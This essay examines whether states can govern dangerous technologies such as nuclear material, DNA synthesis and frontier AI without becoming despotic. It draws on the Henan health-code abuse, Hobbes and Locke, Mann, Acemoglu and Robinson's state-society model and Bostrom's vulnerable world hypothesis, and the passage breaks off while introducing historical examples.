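# Whether states can govern powerful technologies: weak states, authoritarian states and AI surveillance

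## What it takes for a state to govern a powerful technology

Some technologies can do great harm, including nuclear reactors, laboratory work on dangerous germs and advanced artificial intelligence. Governments try to control who uses them and how. To do this, a government must be able to see what people are doing and stop some of them, but it can use the same ability to watch and stop its critics. A state can therefore fail by being too weak to control the technology or by using its power against its own people.

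Events in Henan, a province in central China, show how easily control can turn into abuse. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Chinese cities used phone apps that gave each person a coloured health code. A green code let people board trains and enter shops, while a red code, meant for infected people and their contacts, kept them out. In April 2022 several rural banks in Henan froze their customers' deposits, and in June hundreds of depositors set out to protest in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital. Tham (2022) reported for Reuters, in *China bank protest stopped by health codes turning red, depositors say*, that many saw their codes turn red after they registered the trip or scanned a city code on arrival. Some knew people with no money in the banks who had also travelled to Henan and whose codes stayed green.

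Reuters could not establish at the time whether anyone had done this on purpose, but Party investigators soon found that it was deliberate. According to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*, two Zhengzhou officials had ordered red codes for 1,317 depositors, 871 of whom were outside the province. Zhang's *China officials who abused health codes to stop bank protests punished* gives the purpose in its headline. The officials did not need to build anything new, because a system for stopping carriers of a disease could stop anyone they chose. The danger in this case was a virus, not a technology, but the same problem applies to governing a technology.

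### Hobbes's Leviathan and Locke's reply

The best-known argument for giving a government so much power comes from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651). He argues that people are roughly equal, and that nobody is safe, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with allies. Two people who want the same thing become enemies, and since each knows that the other may attack, the safest course is to attack first. Some people also fight for reputation alone. Hobbes calls this condition war even on days when nobody fights, because everyone knows that fighting may start. People farm, build and trade little because they can't count on keeping the proceeds.

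Hobbes argues that promises alone cannot keep people safe from one another, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words". His solution is for everyone to agree with one another to hand their strength to one man or one assembly, the Leviathan, whose force makes it safe for them to keep their word. A technology that multiplies the damage one person can do makes his starting premise, that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, more plausible.

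Hobbes gives the sovereign almost unlimited powers. It may do whatever it thinks necessary for peace, including acting "beforehand" to prevent discord at home. It decides which opinions are safe, who may speak to crowds and which books may be published. Subjects may not punish it. They cannot accuse it of breaking the bargain, because they made the bargain with one another and the sovereign promised nothing.

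Hobbes opposed limits on the ruler because he thought they led to a regress, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*. If a law limits the ruler, someone must judge whether the ruler has broken it. If every subject judges, factions form and may fight. If a higher authority judges, either that authority has limits too, and the same question comes up again, or it has none, and it is the real sovereign. Hobbes claimed that the worst any government does to its people in general is "scarce sensible" compared with the misery of civil war. He still held that subjects may resist when their lives are in danger, and that they owe no obedience to a ruler who no longer protects them.

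The reply associated with John Locke's *Second Treatise on Government* (1690) accepts that people are bad judges in their own quarrels. But "absolute monarchs are but men", and they judge their own quarrels too, with an army behind them. Locke thinks their subjects are worse off than people with no government, who can at least defend themselves. He compares those who accept such a ruler to people who guard against polecats and foxes but "think it safety, to be devoured by lions". Locke wants published laws, impartial judges and a legislature whose members live under the laws they make.

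The Henan depositors were in roughly the position of Locke's subjects under an absolute ruler, with no judge to turn to. One of the two senior officials lost his posts, the other was demoted, and three subordinates received demerits. A lawyer quoted in Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* pointed out that these were internal Party penalties and that legal liability remained open. Nobody had explained how the officials got the banks' customer details. Publicity brought some of the relief a court might have, since one family's codes turned green again on the day of the heaviest coverage. But Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reports that three weeks after the punishments, depositors were again finding their codes red.

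Hobbes and Locke both want a government that can enforce the law. Locke lists the power to carry out sentences among the things people lack without a government. They disagree about whether a ruler under limits can last. Many countries have divided final authority among courts, legislatures and voters for generations without falling into civil war, which is evidence against Hobbes's strict claim that such a government cannot last. His view that civil war is worse than oppressive government also looks weaker after the twentieth century, when the Nazi and Soviet governments killed millions of people under their control. A narrower worry remains, which is that divided authority takes time to act and some dangers may not allow that time.

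### Power over society and power through it

The phrase "strong state" hides an ambiguity, and the sociologist Michael Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, offers the standard way to clear it up. He takes his definition of the state largely from Max Weber. A state is a distinct set of institutions and staff, with a centre from which political relations radiate over a bounded territory, where it alone makes binding rules. (Weber added a monopoly of physical violence. Mann is wary of that part because it tends to equate the state with military force.)

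Mann then distinguishes two kinds of power. Despotic power is the range of things rulers can do without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its whole territory. Mann illustrates despotic power with a Red Queen who can have anyone near her beheaded on a whim but has little power over people out of her sight. A modern tax office has infrastructural power instead. It can take its share of a wage anywhere in the country before the worker receives the money, but its director cannot have anybody killed.

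Crossing the two kinds of power gives Mann four types of state, with rough historical examples:

| | Little infrastructural power | Much infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| Little despotic power | Feudal: medieval European states | Bureaucratic: modern capitalist democracies |
| Much despotic power | Imperial: ancient Egypt, Rome | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union |

The two powers can conflict. Mann thinks that the Nazi and Soviet states probably traded some reach for their rulers' freedom of action, and that neither mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did. But reach should worry democracies too, because he also thinks that the further a state reaches, the more binding rules it makes and the more likely it is to hold despotic power over individuals and marginal groups, even where powerful groups keep it in check.

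Over the long run, infrastructural power has grown, while despotic power has gone up and down. Mann traces the growth to techniques such as writing, coinage and faster communication, and he notes that none of them belongs to the state alone. Merchants and rebels, for example, can also write letters. A new technique therefore does not by itself determine whether the state or society gains power.

Political scientists now mostly use the term "state capacity" for a government's ability to find out what happens on its territory, carry out its decisions and pay for doing so. The concept is close to Mann's infrastructural power. *Leviathan’s Latent Dimensions* (Hanson and Sigman 2021) divides it into the capacity to raise revenue, to coerce and to administer. Broadstreet's *State Capacity in Historical Political Economy* points out that capacity is latent, because a state does not always use all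 of it. Unused capacity also matters to anyone worried about abuse, because the next government inherits it.

### Four jobs

To govern a technology, a state has to know what is happening, decide in time, enforce its decision, and accept limits on its own power throughout. Civil nuclear power provides a working example of each.

A power reactor runs on uranium and produces plutonium, and a bomb-maker could use either after further processing. Governments therefore make operators keep accounts of their nuclear material, and inspectors compare the accounts with what they measure on site. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. A state can know where the material is without watching the general public, because few people handle it and a power station is hard to hide.

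The time available for a decision varies widely. A regulator can spend years reviewing a reactor design before anyone loads fuel, but has only hours to respond to an accident. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in the early morning of 26 April 1986, residents of Pripyat, the town beside the plant, remained near the burning reactor for about a day and a half before Soviet authorities began evacuating them.

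Enforcement means that people do what the government has decided. In March 2011, days after the Fukushima accident, German authorities ordered the country's seven oldest reactors offline for three months, and the owners complied. Enforcement can falter even when the government has its facts right. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites a field trial of software for finding fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms it flagged did not exist, but the tax department followed up late and unevenly because it had no clear procedure for acting on a flag.

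The German order is also a good example of legal restraint on the state. The utility RWE switched off its Biblis plant and then sued, and in 2013 an administrative court in the state of Hesse ruled that the shutdown order was unlawful. But Biblis stayed shut, because parliament had meanwhile passed a law to phase out nuclear power. The government got the result it wanted, but it needed parliament to achieve it lawfully.

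These jobs can conflict with one another. A hearing before every order would strengthen restraint but slow the decision, and wider monitoring gives a government more information but makes any failure of restraint more harmful. The Zhengzhou officials did three of the four jobs well. They knew who the depositors were, acted within days and reached people in other provinces. Restraint came only afterwards, and only in part.

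### Weak, despotic and inclusive states

In *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2023) derive three kinds of state from a formal model of the contest between elites and the rest of society.

A weak state cannot keep order, enforce its rules or provide basic services. In a lecture, Acemoglu (2015) gives the example of Lebanon, where religious communities hold power themselves and keep the state weak. Such a state tends to fail at enforcing rules, and often at getting the information it needs and making decisions. Officials in Beirut knew for years that a warehouse in the port held some 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can explode. Nobody moved it, and in August 2020 it blew up and killed more than 200 people.

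A despotic state, such as the Soviet Union, dominates its society, and no court, legislature, press or organised public can restrain it. It also has trouble finding out about problems, because people who fear their superiors keep bad news to themselves and officials treat it as secret. No one had told the operators at Chernobyl about a dangerous flaw in the control rods that specialists had noticed years earlier.

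An inclusive state, such as Switzerland, is a capable state that a well-organised society holds in check. Samuel Hammond's essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, *AI and Leviathan* (2023), contrasts Switzerland's 26 largely self-governing cantons with Afghanistan, where clans and mountains have kept the state weak. *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States* (2017), an earlier version of Acemoglu and Robinson's work, argues that such checks increase a state's capacity, and that states in constant competition with society develop the greatest capacity of all. Mann's remark about wartime Britain supports this, but one war is weak evidence.

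Inclusive states are most likely to fail at deciding in time, because so many bodies have a say. Their restraint can also be uneven. A large company like RWE can afford to fight a government order in court, but a poor or unpopular minority may not be able to, which is the gap Mann warned about.

### Where AI comes in

AI is both a technology to govern and a tool that governments can use. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Surveillance means watching people systematically, or collecting data about them, to influence or control what they do.

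By late 2026, frontier models work as agents that take a goal, plan the steps, use software tools and carry on with little supervision. They often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and one user can run many agents at once. As recently as 2025, Bullock and colleagues cited as "early promise" a model that solved 49 percent of a standard set of software problems.

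Bullock and colleagues expect still more capable AI systems to push societies in either direction. Governments could gain enough surveillance and control to become despotic, or private groups could adopt AI faster than public agencies do, until the state loses its authority. In a summary for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, Bullock argues that governments that adopt AI too slowly will fall behind bad actors, while those that adopt it too fast, without safeguards, risk abuse. The argument rests more on theory and foresight than on measured effects. It is a good reason to check any given state for both failures, but it is little help in judging which is more likely there.

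Someone assessing a particular state can begin with what the technology demands, then judge where the state falls between weakness and despotism and whether it could detect and stop a dangerous AI system. They can then test for failure through weakness and through unchecked power, before asking what AI adds to surveillance, whether legal and political limits hold, and whether a despotism backed by AI could become permanent. The choice of powers and limits comes last because it depends on all the other answers.

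## Working out what a technology demands of a government

Governments need different powers to control different dangerous technologies. To control civil nuclear power, a government has to watch a few companies and their stocks of uranium and plutonium. If anyone could build a nuclear bomb at home, it might have to watch everyone. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom works out what a government would need in such a case.

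### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

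Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history that he calls "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the process behind both reactors and atomic bombs. A real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines a history in which a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass were enough to make one.

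He then considers what a government could have done about it. Secrecy would fail, because Szilard could not persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and some would make the discovery anyway. A ban on physics research would lead students to wonder why, and a few would guess right. The police could confiscate glass and batteries, but pieces of glass would still lie everywhere. After the first cities were destroyed, Bostrom expects paid informers, police raids on homes and on-the-spot executions for possessing banned materials. He calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, order breaks down and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

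The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's exact version, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than 50 percent that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza together killed less than half that share of the population.

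The "semi-anarchic default condition" is Bostrom's name for the way the world works now, and it has three features:

- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing, which means stopping an act before it happens. They cannot reliably prevent individuals or small groups from doing illegal things, even things that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose.
- There is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
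- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also distinguishes four ways a technology could devastate the world, which call for different remedies.

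| Type | Bostrom's example | What goes wrong | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction, and a few want to | Policing that stops almost every attempt in advance |
| 2a | Safe first strike: a nuclear power can wipe out its rival's weapons by attacking first | Powerful actors, usually states, have good reasons to do something devastating | Agreements that states cannot break |
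| 2b | Worse global warming: the climate reacts far more strongly to emissions | A great many people each gain from a slightly harmful act | Rules that cover every state, with penalties for violators |
| 0 | Surprising strangelets: a physics experiment converts the planet into an exotic form of matter | A technology that everyone believes to be safe has a hidden flaw | Caution and study, provided nobody else rushes ahead |

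Mass surveillance is central only to the easy-nukes type. Governments can penalise polluters after the fact, and it matters little if a few escape. Watching citizens does not stop their government from launching a first strike, so Bostrom also wants some form of global governance. He thinks stronger control at home might even make war between states more likely, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were good at taxation, conscription and propaganda. A race to build superintelligent AI could belong with the first-strike cases, because the leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

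### One person in a million

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass murder if it were easy, and that no punishment would deter them. The world has about 8.3 billion people, so one in a million is about 8,300. If each of them destroyed a city of a million, they would kill everyone on Earth. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15 percent of the population, or about 1.2 billion people, which would take only about 1,250 successful attacks. Police who stopped 80 percent of the attempts would still miss about 1,660, enough to cross that threshold.

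A technology that lets one person kill billions, such as an engineered virus, sets a much higher standard. Police who stopped 99.9 percent of 8,300 attempts would miss about eight, any one of which could kill billions. This is why Bostrom asks for policing of "extremely high reliability", which no existing state has achieved against any crime.

Bostrom assumes the figure of one in a million and gives no count to support it. He does show that such people exist. Both al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. Sceptics can reply that very few people want destruction for its own sake. Most terrorists have a goal that mass death would not serve, and groups that want to end the world have so far been small and not very competent.

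Suppose the true rate is one in a billion, or about eight people worldwide. If each of them destroyed a city with an easy nuke, the result would be a catastrophe but would fall far short of Bostrom's threshold. With a virus that could kill billions, one of them would be enough to pass it. The rarity of would-be mass killers is therefore a good reason to doubt that easy nukes would lead to devastation on that scale, but a poor reason to doubt that the virus would.

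Bostrom estimates that halving the number of such people would cut the risk from easy-nukes technologies by only 5 or 10 percent. If a new technology lets an ordinary person kill a million people, he thinks it roughly as likely that the limit is ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Those possibilities span almost four factors of ten, and halving the number of killers offsets only about a third of one factor of ten. The estimate assumes that each step is equally likely, which is a guess, but it explains why he puts so little hope in changing people's minds.

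### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what near-perfect policing might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to a computer system, where AI software classifies the wearer's activities and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches the feed and may ask the wearer to explain, or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. Both AI systems and people watch the officers for abuse.

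Bostrom says in a note that he chose the Orwellian name to remind readers of everything such a system could do. He also mentions partial versions. One would put tags only on people of "heightened concern". Another would lock up anyone who seemed more than 1 percent likely to attempt mass murder. He expects the public to accept a hundred innocent prisoners for each real plotter after a few cities had burned. With 8,300 plotters, that ratio would put 830,000 innocent people in prison.

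He suggests that if the cost of monitoring one person fell to about US$140 a year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP. At that price, monitoring 8.3 billion people would cost about $1.16 trillion a year. The International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) projects world GDP for 2026 at $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates and $222.8 trillion after adjusting for purchasing power, since a dollar buys more in poorer countries. Monitoring everyone would cost 0.9 percent of the first figure and 0.5 percent of the second.

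When Bostrom published in 2019, his claim held only with the adjustment. The same calculation for that year's population gives about 1.2 percent of nominal GDP and 0.8 percent of adjusted GDP. Inflation explains part of the change since then, because it raises GDP in dollars while the $140 stays fixed. Nominal GDP is the better measure for cameras and computer chips, which cost about the same everywhere, and adjusted GDP is better for the wages of local staff.

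A world average also obscures differences in what countries could afford. Where annual output per person is under $1,000, $140 is more than 14 percent of it, a larger share than many poor states collect in taxes. The states least able to police their territory would need someone else to buy and run the system.

Bostrom argues that the hypothesis gives one reason for stronger surveillance, with a strength roughly in proportion to how likely the hypothesis is to be true. Many readers take the paper as a proposal to build the panopticon, but he writes that it "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments. He also writes that it says "almost nothing about the potential downsides" because people already know them well, though he briefly lists several, including despots who become safe from rebellion, majorities who impose their views on everyone, and people who grow bland because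 everything they say is recorded. However, he does write that a general ability to survive black balls of the easy-nukes type would require real-time surveillance of the whole world, and this is the claim that critics need to answer.

### Five questions to ask of a technology

Few technologies resemble easy nukes, and a government can often govern them with much less than a panopticon. How intrusive it must be depends on whether the technology needs scarce inputs, how many people could use it to do harm, how visible their preparations are, how fast the harm arrives, and whether potential victims can defend themselves. The amount of harm a single use can do also affects how strict the controls must be. Bostrom thinks the world could probably live with a small nuclear bomb that took five semi-skilled people a year to build. If the same five people could make a virus that killed billions, he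 would expect civilisation to last only a few years.

| | Fissile material | DNA synthesis | Frontier AI training | Downloadable AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce inputs | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Synthesis services and specialised equipment | Advanced chips in large numbers | Almost none after release |
| Who could misuse it | In practice, states | People with laboratory skills | A small number of firms and states | Anyone with suitable hardware |
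| Visible preparation | Large plants, though states have hidden some | Orders for DNA, but little else | Large data centres | Very little |
| Speed of harm | Years to build a bomb, an instant to use it | Weeks or months as a disease spreads | Months of training before any use | Possibly hours, for a cyberattack |
| Defence | Almost none against the blast | Partial, through vaccines, clean air and early detection | Depends on what the model can do | Good where owners can fix their software, weaker elsewhere |
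| Whom the state must watch | Nuclear operators | DNA suppliers, their customers and some laboratories | Chip buyers and AI developers | Every user, unless it acts before release or protects the targets |

Fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that can sustain a nuclear explosion, is the easiest of the four to control. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows no group outside government has ever had one. Control has still taken decades of diplomacy and inspection, and Iran secretly built two enrichment plants, exposed in 2002 and 2009. Control also depends on the technology staying difficult. Bostrom would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because a method that used less energy and smaller buildings would be easier to hide.

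DNA synthesis means building DNA from a written sequence. Researchers order synthetic DNA from suppliers for ordinary work, and an attacker could order parts of a dangerous virus in the same way. A supplier can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Bostrom would go further and leave synthesis to a small number of closely monitored companies, so that nobody else could simply buy a synthesis machine. He also favours background checks for staff in some laboratories. He sees two gaps in the existing rules. An attacker can move to a country with laxer rules, and the rules concentrate on samples of germs although information and technique increasingly matter. Even if governments closed both gaps, they would be watching only one industry and its customers, not the rest of the population.

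The evidence on AI is mixed. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that AI has no bottleneck comparable to uranium, because the main techniques are public and rival states can match the best models within months. They regard American limits on chip exports as a modest measure that does little to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. Their argument is persuasive for developers who follow, but less so for the leading developer, who still needs many advanced chips in buildings that are hard to hide. A government may therefore be able to find the first developer of a dangerous model even if it can't stop later ones.

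A government's position gets much worse once a developer releases an open-weight model. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run or change the model on hardware the developer does not control. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. The government cannot recall the copies, and to enforce a ban on owning them, it would have to look inside private computers. The panopticon's tags could do this without breaking any encryption, by filming the screens.

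The state has less intrusive options. It can test a model before the developer publishes it or, once people are using it, control what an attacker needs next. Someone who uses a downloaded model for advice on making a virus still needs DNA, equipment and practical skill. On present evidence, none of the four technologies requires watching everyone. A virus that untrained people could make from common supplies would come closest, because the state would have no scarce inputs to control and defences would still be slow.

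### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should put most of their effort into resilience, meaning the capacity of a system to deal with harm. In practice this means acting in advance so that an attack or a leaked model does less damage. They contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which tries to limit how many people can obtain powerful AI.

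They argue that a model often lacks the information needed to determine whether a request is harmful. A persuasive email may be marketing, or it may be phishing, a trick to steal someone's password. That depends on what the sender does with it, which the model has no way to observe. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work against phishing whether a person or an AI wrote it, without limiting what honest people can write.

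Another argument is that restriction is brittle. If safety depends on keeping a model in few hands, one theft or one cheaper training method can end it, and nobody will have prepared. Kapoor and Narayanan also expect the restrictions to grow, because a government enforcing them would have to license models, limit open-weight releases and perhaps control where researchers may work. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. It later backed down, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

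Their best evidence comes from computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders used these tools too, and had better access to their own systems than attackers did. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that fifteen-year-olds could once bring down leading websites, and they warn that schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended. The older tools only found flaws, so an AI agent that can also plan and carry out an attack is a bigger change than this history covers.

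The case is weaker for biology. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, but a vaccine takes months to develop and people have to receive it one by one. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend measures such as screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials. These are also restrictions, but on laboratories and their suppliers rather than AI companies, so the disagreement in biology is mostly about whom to restrict.

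*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives two reasons for pessimism about relying on defence. Defences would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction, and threats of retaliation do little to deter suicide attackers. Under Bostrom's definition, a technology is a black ball only if it devastates the world by default, so someone who expects vaccines or better masks to suffice is denying that the technology is a black ball. Nobody can settle whether defences would suffice against a technology that has not been invented.

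One can support resilience without thinking that AI is an ordinary technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) rejects that premise but allows that the policy conclusions may be right, because defenders must not slow down while adversaries speed up. Narayanan and Kapoor sort their own proposals by how much each depends on the premise. Early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government would help whatever AI turns out to be. Promoting open models and spreading authority among many regulators would help against ordinary misuse, but they concede that these steps could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they would pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course.

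Resilience is less intrusive than surveillance but no easier to organise, because it also takes a capable state. Legislators have to fund it, agencies have to work together, and someone has to warn small hospitals and town councils. Kapoor and Narayanan think the US federal government is bad at this kind of work, which is one reason an order from the president to a few AI companies looks attractive. A weak state would struggle even more.

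### The danger from the state that watches

Surveillance could also create some of the enemies it is meant to catch. Milan Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarian rule radicalises people, so heavier surveillance could enlarge the apocalyptic residual and seem to justify even more surveillance. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković offers no measurements of how often such radicalisation happens. The effect on risk should also be small if Bostrom is right that halving the number of willing killers would barely lower it. Doubling their number should then barely raise the risk, and a system that intercepted most of them would still reduce it overall.

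Ćirković would rather work on deradicalising people and map possible technologies in advance, so that governments know which ones could devastate civilisation and can avoid developing them. The map would help governments ask the right questions early, but it could also show attackers which technologies to look for. Bostrom warns that research on risks can create new ones in this way.

A more serious objection is that the state with the panopticon may be more dangerous than the people it watches. Governments have killed far more people among their own subjects than any private group has killed. Bostrom himself considers the possibility that rulers with an AI police force and robot workers would no longer need to fear that mass killing would start a revolt or ruin the economy. He thinks that in many such cases they would have less reason to kill, because they would be secure and rich, but they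 would still be the ones deciding.

Bostrom argues against waiting for a clear threat, because a government could have only days or even hours to respond, while a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and the next week a blogger might explain how anyone could use it to kill millions. The Cold War gives little reason to expect quick action, because both sides accepted that nuclear war was possible and still disarmed only in part. Bostrom therefore considers building the system early and leaving most of it switched off. He admits that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", but argues that a careful project in calm times might prevent a worse one that a frightened government would start after a disaster.

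To lower the risk, he suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before the system operates, and showing officials only the information they need for a legitimate purpose. The health codes in Henan had no such protection, since nobody outside the officials' own chain of command had to consent. Officials would be just as tempted to misuse a system on standby, and the bodies with the power to refuse would have to exist before anyone switched it on. Independent courts and legislatures take at least as long to build as a network of cameras, so the argument about time also applies to them.

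In practice Bostrom would start with narrower measures, such as tracking dangerous materials, checking laboratory staff and improving protection for whistleblowers. Kapoor and Narayanan want several of the same things. They disagree with him about how to prepare for a black ball that nobody has foreseen, because Bostrom thinks targeted measures may not be enough against it. A government that prepares with general surveillance accepts a known danger of abuse to protect against a technology that may not exist, which is hardest to justify where no court or legislature can stop the abuse.

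## Placing a state between weakness and despotism

Before giving a state new powers, people need to know how strong the state and its society are. Acemoglu and Robinson built a model to explain how the two grow stronger or weaker together, and why similar countries can end up with weak, despotic or inclusive states.

### A contest between two players

One player is the elite that controls the state, and the other is society, meaning everyone else. The elite builds state capacity, such as tax offices, police and courts. Society builds societal capacity, its ability to organise through associations, parties, protests or strikes. Both kinds of capacity can benefit everyone, because a capable state provides roads and law enforcement, and people who cooperate well produce more. But each side can also use its capacity against the other.

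State capacity, s, and societal capacity, x, each run from 0 to 1. In every period both sides choose an amount to build, i, and both lose a fixed amount, δ, to wear and tear. They then fight over who sets policy and takes the country's income. The elite wins if

s ≥ x + σ

where σ is luck, a random number that is usually close to zero. The elite's chance of winning depends only on its lead over society, and Acemoglu and Robinson write it as H(s − x). Society wins the rest of the time.

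Building capacity is costly, and it costs more for a side that has little. The elite's cost of building an amount i is

- cₛ(i), if s > γₛ
- cₛ(i) + (γₛ − s) × i, if s ≤ γₛ

Here s is the capacity left over from the previous period and γₛ is a threshold. Society's cost has the same form, with x in place of s. Below the threshold, each unit costs extra, and the extra cost grows as capacity falls. Acemoglu and Robinson's example is Britain's excise tax, which could not work until the government had trained, paid and supervised officers across the country. After that, collecting more tax was cheap. They think the same is true of protest movements, which need organisations before they can act on a national scale.

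Their computer simulation sets the loss at 0.1 per period, both thresholds at 0.35 and the basic cost of building at 3.25 × i². (A footnote also sets the income at stake at 0.6, but then even two equal sides would shrink. An income of 1, the value in the main model, produces the pattern they describe.)

With these numbers, two equal sides each have a 50 percent chance of winning, and an extra 0.1 of capacity would raise one side's chance to 60 percent. If the elite is 0.6 ahead, it already wins 95 percent of the time, and an extra 0.1 would add less than 3 percentage points. Society would gain about 4 points from the same increase. Extra capacity matters most when the contest is close, so both sides work hardest then.

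Each side builds until the next bit of capacity would cost more than it is worth. When both are above the threshold, they build the same amount:

| Gap between the sides | Stronger side's chance of winning | Each side builds | Change after losing 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.154 | +0.054 |
| 0.2 | 69% | 0.139 | +0.039 |
| 0.4 | 85% | 0.101 | +0.001 |
| 0.6 | 95% | 0.053 | −0.047 |

### The three outcomes

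The dividing line in this example is a gap of about 0.40. If the gap is smaller, both sides grow to the maximum of 1, and the state becomes inclusive.

If the state leads by more than that, both sides weaken. Society's strength eventually drops below 0.35, where rebuilding it takes extra effort, and keeps falling to zero. The elite also lets its own capacity decline, but only to about 0.40, where the benefit of a little more capacity just justifies the effort of maintaining it. The result is a despotic state. A weak state is the reverse, with society at about 0.40 and the state at zero.

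The inclusive state therefore ends up with a capacity of 1 and the despotic state with 0.40. Acemoglu and Robinson base their claim that inclusive states become the most capable on this result, but the claim depends on what rulers want capacity for. In the simplest version of the model, they want it only to beat society, so they stop building once society is helpless. Acemoglu and Robinson show that the same three outcomes still occur when capacity also raises national income. But a ruler who feared foreign enemies would have a reason to keep building however weak society was, and in the model war only shifts a country's starting position.

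The three outcomes also require both sides to be short-sighted. If they care enough about the future, only the inclusive outcome remains, because even a helpless society would accept a few periods of difficult organising in return for a lasting share of power. Acemoglu and Robinson find impatience plausible, since ruling families die out and lose wars, but the degree of impatience the model needs is less plausible. In the 2018 version of *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States*, the simulation results match the short-sighted case only when the discount rate is above 100, and at 30 they already look very different. At a rate of 100, the players care about little beyond the next hundredth of a period, while neglected capacity takes up to ten periods to disappear. The model explains well why close competition makes both sides work harder, but it gives weaker support to the idea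 that a country stays stuck in despotism or weakness.

### One shock, opposite effects

Suppose a war forces three countries to add 0.2 to their state capacity. With the same numbers as before, the increase changes nothing in one country, moves another out of weakness and pushes the third into despotism.

| Society | State before the war | State after it | Long-run outcome without the war | Long-run outcome with it |
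|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Weak | Weak |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Weak | Inclusive |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 | Inclusive | Despotic |

In the country that becomes inclusive, the war cuts society's lead from 0.5 to 0.3, which is small enough for both sides to start growing. In the country that becomes despotic, the war raises the state's lead from 0.25 to 0.45, and both sides begin to decline. The despotic country's state is stronger at first but ends up with a capacity of 0.40 instead of 1.

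The sociologist Charles Tilly wrote that "War made the state, and the state made war", but later researchers have found many exceptions. In the model, a war's effect depends on the balance beforehand, which could explain the exceptions. The same reasoning applies to foreign aid for a police force or a new surveillance technology.

Some countries may be unable to reach a balanced position. In the basic model, a weak state has to pass through the inclusive region before it can become despotic, but historically many countries have gone straight from one to the other. The 2018 version accounts for this by making how hard it is to build capacity depend on whether state or society is ahead when both are below the threshold. The inclusive region then disappears at low levels of capacity, and whichever side gets slightly ahead pulls further ahead. In this version, strengthening the state where both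 are very weak is likely to lead to despotism unless society grows stronger as well.

### Prussia, Switzerland and Montenegro

Acemoglu and Robinson illustrate the three outcomes with European countries that had much in common. Switzerland and Brandenburg, the core of the later Prussian state, both belonged to the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of mostly German territories. Switzerland and Montenegro were both mountainous and had feuding clans that lived by herding.

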